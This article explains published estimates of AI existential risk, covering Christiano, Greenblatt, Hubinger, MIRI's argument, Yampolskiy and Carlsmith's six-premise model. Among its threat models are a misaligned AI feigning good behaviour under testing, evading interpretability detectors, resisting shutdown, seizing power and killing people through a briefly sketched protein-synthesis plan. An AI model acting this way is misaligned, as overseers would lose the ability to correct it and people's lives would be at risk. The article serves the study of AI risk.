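# How likely is AI catastrophe? Near-certain, high and low estimates and the scenarios behind them

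## What a probability of doom measures

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term developed on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, where the programmer Tim Tyler apparently first used it in a 2009 comment. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two pioneers of machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists published values from zero, for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

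Much of the worry is about misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, and it is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. One such AI, or a group of them, might seize decisive power over humanity within a short time (a sudden takeover). Humans might also lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no single seizure of power (gradual disempowerment). Or people might use AI to make weapons that cause mass death. When someone gives only a percentage, readers can rarely tell which of these scenarios that person had in mind.

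### Degrees of belief

P(doom) is a degree of belief. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how many were wet, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once. Someone whose P(doom) is 10% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Hinton, who gave a range of 10% to 20% in August 2026, told CNN that anyone offering such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Inside the AI companies, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% can simply express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

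Guesses of this sort still have to follow the rules of probability. Extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", and a catastrophe before 2030 cannot be more likely than one before 2100. Waiting to see what happens will also do little to settle who was right. Suppose one person gives catastrophe within ten years a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. They have then given a safe decade chances of 99% and 90%, so ten safe years would favour the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

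### Outcome, deadline, condition, causes

Most confusion over these numbers arises because people don't specify what they are estimating. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) wanted people to drop the term because it covers so many questions. These include whether AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across the board), or shortly after superintelligence, and King counts about ten more. A usable estimate has to specify four things.

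A probability of doom depends first on which outcome counts as doom. The narrowest is extinction. A broader one is the death of most people. An AI takeover is different from both, since humans might survive it. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose for good the ability to decide their collective future, covers takeovers with survivors as well as slower losses of control. *Levels of Doom*, an essay from the same forum culture, observes that readers tend to understand "disempowerment" either as a synonym for extinction or as a rather pleasant future. Some public figures are even vaguer about the outcome. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can recover, and "existential"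 for harms from which it cannot.

A person's p(doom) can vary widely with the deadline, even if their outlook stays the same. A reader replying to King's essay on another forum described people who think that present language models will never reach AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align when it comes. Such people can hold a high p(doom) by 2100 and a low one by 2030. Some forecasters set the deadline relative to an event, such as "within ten years of powerful AI", which leaves the calendar date open.

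The condition is whatever the holder takes for granted. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened, and it links to the overall probability by a simple rule:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence before a given deadline, puts doom at 60% if that happens, and ignores every other danger from AI. Their overall figure is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Asked for a p(doom), they could truthfully answer "60%" or "30%". A less obvious difference is that some forecasters assume people will work hard to prevent the catastrophe, while others estimate the risk if nobody does.

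Finally, a probability of doom depends on which causes it includes. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, where people employ AI to do harm; misalignment; and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through society, even if no single system or person misbehaves. Someone who counts only misalignment will report a lower probability than someone with identical beliefs who counts all three.

Counting more outcomes, extending the deadline or including more causes can't lower an estimate, but adding a condition can raise or lower it.

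### Three bands

Sorting estimates into near-certain (above 90%), high (10% to 90%) and low (below 10%) is useful, but the cut-offs are conventions, and an estimate can cross one while the argument behind it stays the same. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one argument for catastrophe into six premises and arrived at about 5% by 2070. A note from May 2022 raised the estimate to above 10%, which moved it from the low band to the high one, although the argument still had the same outcome, deadline and causes. Carlsmith had called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective, and wanted readers to argue about the premises more than the total.

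The high band is also very wide. It includes both a person at 12%, who expects humanity to avoid catastrophe, and a person at 85%, who expects catastrophe to happen. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* instead sorts people by their reasoning: whether they think external controls on AI are enough, could be enough with effort, fall short, or cannot work because alignment is unsolvable. This grouping reflects the disagreement more closely, but it requires knowing why each person chose their number, and many have never explained.

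### Paul Christiano's several numbers

Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published an unusually full set of estimates in April 2023. In them, he uses "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
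| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

A reporter could accurately have reported Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Grey and Segerie's list gives 46%. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes a podcast in which Christiano gave a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. The two podcast figures are compatible because the larger one covers much more than takeover. It even includes disasters that Christiano would not describe as coming "from AI", in which AI speeds up technological change in general and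 something else does the damage.

The numbers also depended on how hard people would try to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by human-built AI assumed realistic attempts to prevent one. With no such attempts, his estimate rose to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world. He advised readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and admitted to saying 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others.

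In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, because AI that automates AI research could make capabilities grow very fast. A footnote put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano's 2023 estimate was also 15%, but it covered the whole period until human mental work becomes basically obsolete, however long that took. If "loss of control" means roughly what "takeover" meant in 2023, Christiano now assigns as much risk to three years as to that whole period before, and the risk of later years would add to it.

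The two 2026 figures also imply that the danger rises over time. If the risk is 4% in the first year, it must average nearly 6% a year over the next two to reach a total of 15% by the end of the third. This increase deserves little weight, because Christiano says he has no model that would produce stable estimates.

### From takeover to extinction

Christiano's 2023 table puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how deadly a takeover would be in more detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, during the debate over the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans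 that the AIs largely honour, and extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Given a takeover, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die.

Greenblatt reasons that an AI with total power and no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would take very little, probably less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a weak motive might be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%, either because the AI cares slightly about humans or because others with power would trade with it for human survival. After allowing for cases where a weak motive fails, industrial expansion accounts for roughly a 15% chance of extinction. An AI that actively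 wants people dead adds about 4%, and killing during the takeover adds about 5%, for a total close to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity and brings expected deaths to around half.

The overall chance of extinction through AI takeover is the chance of takeover multiplied by the chance that takeover leads to extinction. A person who gives takeover a 40% chance and accepts Greenblatt's 25% for the second number gets 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. Someone who agrees about the takeover but thinks it would almost always kill everyone, say 90% of the time, gets 36%. One reader told Greenblatt that the chance of an AI caring even a little was 10% to 15% at most, which would push the result well towards the higher figure. Such disagreements matter a good deal when comparing two people's p(doom), though Greenblatt considers moderate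 ones fairly unimportant for deciding what to do, since humanity loses control of its future in either case.

### Reading one estimate: Evan Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning about the industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, in which he affirmed a belief that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

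Hubinger's estimate is for literal extinction, the narrowest reading of doom, by around September 2036. Hubinger attached no condition, so the figure already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If the chance of that were one half, the risk given superintelligence would have to exceed 20%. The causes are less clear. Hubinger's wording does not exclude people using AI to kill, but the post goes on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* also reports that Hubinger rates existing models as a low risk and worries about future systems that improve themselves. Misaligned superintelligence must therefore account for most of the estimated risk.

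"Above 10%" is also a lower bound, and a high one for such a narrow outcome. If extinction came only through takeover, and only a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, the chance of takeover within the decade would have to be above 40%. Hubinger may think takeovers are deadlier than Greenblatt does, but this is unclear from the post. Comparing this number with Christiano's 46% would make Hubinger seem much less worried, but their estimates for extinction alone are far closer.

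### Chains of steps and alternative routes

People also construct their estimates in different ways. A conjunctive argument, such as Carlsmith's, needs every step to hold, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. If catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The multiplication is valid only if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

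In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough to cause catastrophe. With three independent routes at 10% each, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. If the routes exclude one another, the probabilities add, which is how Christiano's 22%, 9% and 15% come to 46%. If they tend to occur together, say because all three become dangerous only in a reckless arms race, the total could fall as low as 10%.

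The structure of an estimate can matter more than the numbers put into it. If we reverse the first example, so that humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, each with an 80% chance, then 26% is the chance of survival.

### Certain doom and conditional doom

Most people called "doomers" believe that doom is nearly certain *if* somebody builds superintelligence, at least with methods and knowledge like today's, rather than that it is coming whatever anyone does. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the condition in its title. Its co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dislikes it when people exchange p(doom) figures for this reason. In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he argues that "you want action-conditional doom", a probability for each thing humanity might do. He suggests that people exchange their views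 on the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, which assumes that some policy would.

By the formula given earlier, the same conditional belief can produce an overall p(doom) in any of the three bands. Suppose someone thinks doom is 95% likely if superintelligence arrives and, for simplicity, impossible if it does not. If they think superintelligence is 98% likely to arrive, their overall p(doom) is 93%. If they think it is 50% likely, the figure is about 48%. If they came to believe that an international ban would cut the likelihood to 10%, their p(doom) would be 9.5%, a low estimate by the bands above, even though they would still think doom 95% likely if superintelligence arrived.

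Christiano's 2026 statement has the same two layers. It includes the 15% estimate over three years and a blunter conditional prediction. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and adds that "most people could die".

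## The case that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

The best-known case for near-certain doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 online introduction to the same argument, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

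The argument is that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than design them. Training selects for good behaviour, which leaves the goals behind it unpredictable. If a system far more capable than humans pursued almost any goal, people would be an obstacle or a source of raw material. Humanity would lose the resulting conflict in ways it could not foresee, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky gave many of the supporting reasons in a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and the book's online supplement covers objections that the book leaves out.

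### Growing an AI

Engineers write the learning algorithm behind a modern AI, but they don't write the behaviour that results. A neural network is a vast collection of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly by gradient descent, which nudges each number in the direction that improves the network's score on some measure. Nobody decides what any particular number will do. In an interview quoted in *The Problem*, Geoffrey Hinton compared writing the algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution".

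As a result, engineers cannot look up a system's goals in its code. Some researchers study a network's internals to work out what it is computing, but Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it would be ridiculous to conclude from their progress that the problem was under control. MIRI doubts that even much better tools would be enough. The abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous, such as planning around obstacles, are the ones that would make it useful, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to find and remove. *AGI Ruin* argues that training a model until a detector stops finding alarming thoughts in it selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that the detector misses.

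### Evolution and birth control

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI towards a target does not give it that target as a goal, and their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for only one very simple measure, roughly the number of copies of their genes they passed on, yet hardly anyone cares how many copies of their genes exist. People care about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet or fatty food. Once they had the technology, they invented contraception and junk food, which provide the pleasure without the reproductive benefit. Yudkowsky made this point long before the book, in an essay on Read the Sequences, where he notes that the human brain makes sex enjoyable whether or not it could produce children.

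The analogy is meant to show that training on even an exact, simple target can produce a mind that pursues something else, and that the difference can stay hidden until the mind has new options. Yudkowsky emphasises the timing. He estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, and that even farming did not break the link between what people wanted and what natural selection favoured. Contraception and other modern technology broke it much later, and quickly. An AI might similarly behave well in every test its developers run, then stop once it has other ways to achieve its goals. Soares used this analogy when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope.

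Yudkowsky thinks training can make a system competent in new situations without making it well-meaning in them. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a strange goal as long as that goal leads to approved behaviour during training. Similarly, human intelligence carried over from the savannah to the Moon landings, but human desires did not stay tied to reproduction. The people who rate an AI's answers also make systematic errors, and a system that learned to maximise their ratings would learn to exploit those errors.

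Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting the AI to adopt the chosen goal. The story of the genie who grants a wish too literally illustrates a failure of outer alignment. MIRI considers both problems unsolved but worries more about inner alignment, because the choice of goal matters little until developers can reliably instil one.

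Critics question how closely gradient descent resembles evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution is a single data point but gives it special weight because it is the only observed case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

### Why a strange goal would be fatal

In this argument, a system has a "goal" if it consistently steers towards an outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which always plays to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be just as persistent, because long real-world projects keep running into trouble and a system that stopped pursuing its goal at every setback would never finish one. AI companies are deliberately building systems that can complete such projects, because that ability is worth a lot of money.

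Suppose such a system has an aim that doesn't include human welfare. Whatever the aim is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its aim. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In Yudkowsky's words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of a system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it, but they didn't find one.

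None of this requires the AI to hate anyone. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's supplement, argues against expecting an AI to keep humans around for their usefulness, since humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

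Ryan Greenblatt expects most takeovers to leave survivors, largely because the AI would probably have some weak motive to spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar idea in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Their best guess is that an AI wouldn't care at all, but for the sake of argument they imagine one with millions or billions of preferences, including a slight one for "free people getting what they want". It might spend a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference, which would be plenty to satisfy it.

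They still expect this to go badly, partly because preferences interfere with one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them. The AI could also interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

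Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Humans survive in several of them, so this reply better supports the claim that humanity would lose its future than the claim that everyone would die. To argue for extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their view that the AI would have no such preference in the first place.

### Playing against Stockfish

Chess also helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure that humanity would lose. Anyone can predict that an amateur will lose to Stockfish, but nobody can reliably predict its moves, because a person who could would play as well as Stockfish does. Critics often ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, but on this analogy, being unable to answer is no reason to expect humanity to win.

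The real world also offers more room for surprise than chess, where both players know the rules. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. A superintelligence might similarly exploit facts about chemistry or the human mind that humans haven't discovered.

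*AGI Ruin* describes one possible attack. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins without knowing what they are for. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He expects a real one to think of something better, so showing that this plan wouldn't work would not change his conclusion.

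The comparison with Stockfish applies only if the gap in ability is very large. MIRI expects it to be, since computers have tended to pass quickly through the human level at a task. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero went from scratch to playing far better than any human in three days, without studying any human games. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is much easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that several such advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would each be enough on its own to put AI well ahead of humans in science and engineering.

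Yudkowsky doesn't think people could protect themselves by setting several superintelligences against each other. Such systems might be able to inspect one another's code and so make agreements they could trust. Humans could not take part in these agreements, so he expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

### The first critical try

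Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky thinks this would work for superintelligence too if people could survive the failures, and that with unlimited retries researchers would solve alignment within about a century. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work. But he claims that nobody knows those methods now, and that the first serious failure will kill everyone.

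Developers can repeatedly test systems too weak to wipe out humanity, but at some point they will run one that is strong enough, and what they learned from the weaker systems will have to work on it the first time. Some problems may not show up until then. No system can seriously weigh a real opportunity to overpower its makers until it has one, and an AI that understands it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Yudkowsky roughly guesses that if alignment problems were listed in the order they first arise, such deception would appear about midway through the list. About half of the problems would then arise only after AIs had begun to hide such problems.

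Yudkowsky sets a low bar for solving alignment. He would accept an AI that performed some task large enough to protect the world if it had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He also believes that researchers who could get the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. His estimates are extreme partly because he expects alignment methods either to fail almost completely or to work fairly well, and therefore sees little reason to settle on a number in between.

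### Easy and hard calls

In "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the introduction to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an easy call that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence. The hard calls include when it will arrive, what it will want and how it will kill people. *The Problem* is quite vague on timing. In 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

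MIRI argues in *The Problem* that most of the goals an AI could have would be very bad for humans, and that most of the states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. If so, we can be confident of a bad outcome without knowing which goals an AI will have, even though knowing less normally warrants less confidence. Similarly, someone with one lottery ticket can expect to lose without knowing anything about the draw. This reasoning works only if the AI's goals are drawn from such a wide range, as the evolution analogy is meant to show.

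The argument for ruin is also disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures could be enough to cause it. Soares argued in 2022 that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, and complained that people thought he believed this of catastrophe. He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse. For humanity to survive, he argued, at least one leading organisation would need a workable plan for using AI to protect the world, and enough of a lead to carry it out carefully. Its researchers would have to notice every lethal problem in time to solve it. Its managers would have to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and nobody could leak the technology to less careful competitors.

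Soares does not simply multiply the chances of success together, a method he has criticised in other people's arguments for low risk. Success on some requirements can make up for failure on others. For example, very good technical work might compensate for poor coordination between companies. The requirements are also correlated, since a civilisation that meets one is more likely to meet the rest. Adding more requirements therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity becomes much more competent than Soares expects.

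He thought this was unlikely, and pointed out that the US government blocked private testing during the COVID-19 pandemic. His estimate therefore depends on a low opinion of institutions as well as claims about machine learning. Someone who accepted everything he says about AI but had more faith in governments and companies could reach a noticeably lower estimate.

### Fast or slow takeoff

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. They think a fast "takeoff", in which an AI improves itself and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, is fairly likely, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

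The problem of the first critical try would remain even in a slow takeoff. If AI improved in a thousand small steps, developers would still have to rely on their methods for systems that could kill everyone, having tested them only on systems that couldn't. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the same point and complains that some audiences keep mistaking it for a claim about sudden takeoffs.

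Speed matters more for deciding when to act. A small change in an underlying quantity can have a very large effect. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and it runs away if each produces slightly more. Human brains differ anatomically from chimpanzee brains mainly in being three or four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years up to GPT-4, according to an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. Nobody knows whether AI is close to a similar threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't want governments to wait until the danger is obvious.

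Slower progress might allow time for a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that could prompt people to stop or change course. Soares considers relying on one wishful thinking. The pandemic was a warning about future pandemics, and he was not impressed by what governments learned from it.

### Stopping everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe only if somebody builds superintelligence, so they think a worldwide halt would prevent it. MIRI (2025) thinks that even if all development were banned except for a single project under tight international controls, by far the most likely outcome would be that everyone dies. The project would no longer have to race, but it would face the same technical problem as a private company.

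*AGI Ruin* argues that a voluntary pause by the leading companies would also not be enough. Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. As chips and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker groups could gain that ability. An agreement among the strongest developers would therefore only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

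In 2022 Yudkowsky seemed to have little hope of averting catastrophe. On 1 April of that year he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). By 2025 MIRI was telling governments that a sufficiently aggressive response could still avert catastrophe. Its technical argument had barely changed, and its figure of more than 90% applies only if there is no such response.

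### Yampolskiy and the long run

Roman Yampolskiy's slightly higher estimate, 99.9%, rests on a different claim. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, however good their methods. If he is right, the only safe course is never to build one. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable but that people are about to attempt it far too early, so a long halt would give researchers time to find the answer.

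The two arguments also differ on when the danger comes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of it when AI first becomes able to overpower humanity, so their estimate would be about the same for the ten years after that point as for the thousand years after it. Yampolskiy's argument is about permanent control, which has to succeed every year the system exists.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long enough period. If the chance of losing control is 1% in each year, given that people have kept control until then, the chance of losing it at some point within *n* years is

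P(loss of control within *n* years) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and 99.9% over roughly 690 years. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 1% can therefore agree with Yampolskiy's number over a long enough period. To reach 99.9% within a century, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 7%.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never goes down. If it started at 1% but halved every year as people got better at controlling AI, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Yampolskiy's near-certainty therefore requires that people never learn to control superintelligence well enough for the yearly risk to fall towards zero.

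## The case for a high but far from certain risk

A person can accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about AI and still expect humanity to survive. Joe Carlsmith agrees that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", and that such agents would by default have reasons to seek power. But in 2021 he put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, because he saw several points at which people might avoid the danger or recover from it. His argument doesn't depend on an AI improving itself very quickly, or on a single AI taking over the world.

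### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what they could do with more power over it. They don't have to be superintelligent. AlphaGo makes plans, but it doesn't qualify because it models only the Go board.

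Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
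| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is his own forecast, informed by expert opinion and by research at Open Philanthropy. In one model, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, "transformative" AI had a better than 65% chance of arriving by 2070. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than his 65%, but thought anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

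Carlsmith expected strong incentives because many valuable tasks seem to need planning and a broad understanding of the world. Training might also produce planners even if developers didn't want them. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do the work just as well. He distrusted his intuition that certain tasks "of course" require an agent.

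The alignment premise is harder to judge. A fully aligned system would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation. Carlsmith thought such a system would be very difficult to build with machine learning, for much the same reasons as MIRI. But people may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it meets. They can limit what it can do, monitor it, and train it hard against any power-seeking they can see. He also doubted that dangerous systems would often look attractive to deploy. A system could pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. But a company might overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or release one it knew to be risky because a rival was about to do the same. He gave the premise a 40% probability.

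If developers reach that point, Carlsmith thought serious accidents were more likely than not. He expected a good number of warning shots first, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But many organisations would have access to the technology, and some would be careless. He was also pessimistic about international coordination, given the record on climate change.

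Damage on that scale would be far less severe than humans losing control. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that it would escalate that far, because the world might "get its act together", especially if AI were improving gradually.

Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to reject the last premise in the hope that a very intelligent AI would discover what is truly good and build a better future than humans could. An AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned what people mean by "right". He accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice, but he wants humanity to make that choice deliberately.

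### How firm the 5% was

Carlsmith regarded his total as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because one could happen even if some of the premises were false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so, or less capable systems might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also leaves out people using AI to seize power, and any misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

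Only part of the low number comes from doubt about whether the technology will arrive. If APS systems do become feasible, the risk is still only about 8% (the total divided by 65%). Carlsmith disagrees with MIRI mainly about the three middle premises: that alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks safe, that deployed systems do serious damage, and that nobody stops the escalation. He gives all three together a chance of about 10%. Raising each to 95% and leaving his other numbers unchanged would bring the total to 42%.

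When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worried that using more premises might lower the estimate, since people hesitate to call any claim nearly certain and every factor below 100% reduces the product. So he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

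Two broader doubts added to his scepticism about the argument. It describes "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. His friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which could also have distorted his judgement.

Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% in May 2022 but did not change the individual numbers. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, the product would have risen only to 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about at least one of the later steps, or given more weight to routes outside the six premises.

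### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these claims is false. They argue that every story in which humanity survives is speculative, which is the same objection sceptics often raise against stories of AI catastrophe.

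They use "destroy" loosely to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude an AI government that leaves people free to run their private lives, which many others would count as permanent disempowerment. They also look a few thousand years ahead, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070.

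Humanity could survive because of a technical plateau, in which researchers never work out how to build an AI powerful enough to be a threat. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because AI that reaches human level could help to improve AI, and each improvement could speed up the next. The threat also doesn't require superintelligence, because millions of AIs at roughly human level, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough. Defenders of the plateau reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Such problems could delay dangerous AI by decades, but a plateau has to last for millennia to keep humanity safe.

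A worldwide ban could also work. It might cover only systems more capable than today's, all machine learning, or, at the extreme, programming languages. But many decision-makers don't believe in the danger, and those who do would have to give up something very valuable. Developers are also in a race in which the winner collects most of the rewards while everyone shares the risk. Accidents might make a ban more likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

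Safety research could therefore make catastrophe more likely by preventing smaller accidents that would have led people to restrict AI. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want researchers to prepare to use an accident to secure a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen in general.

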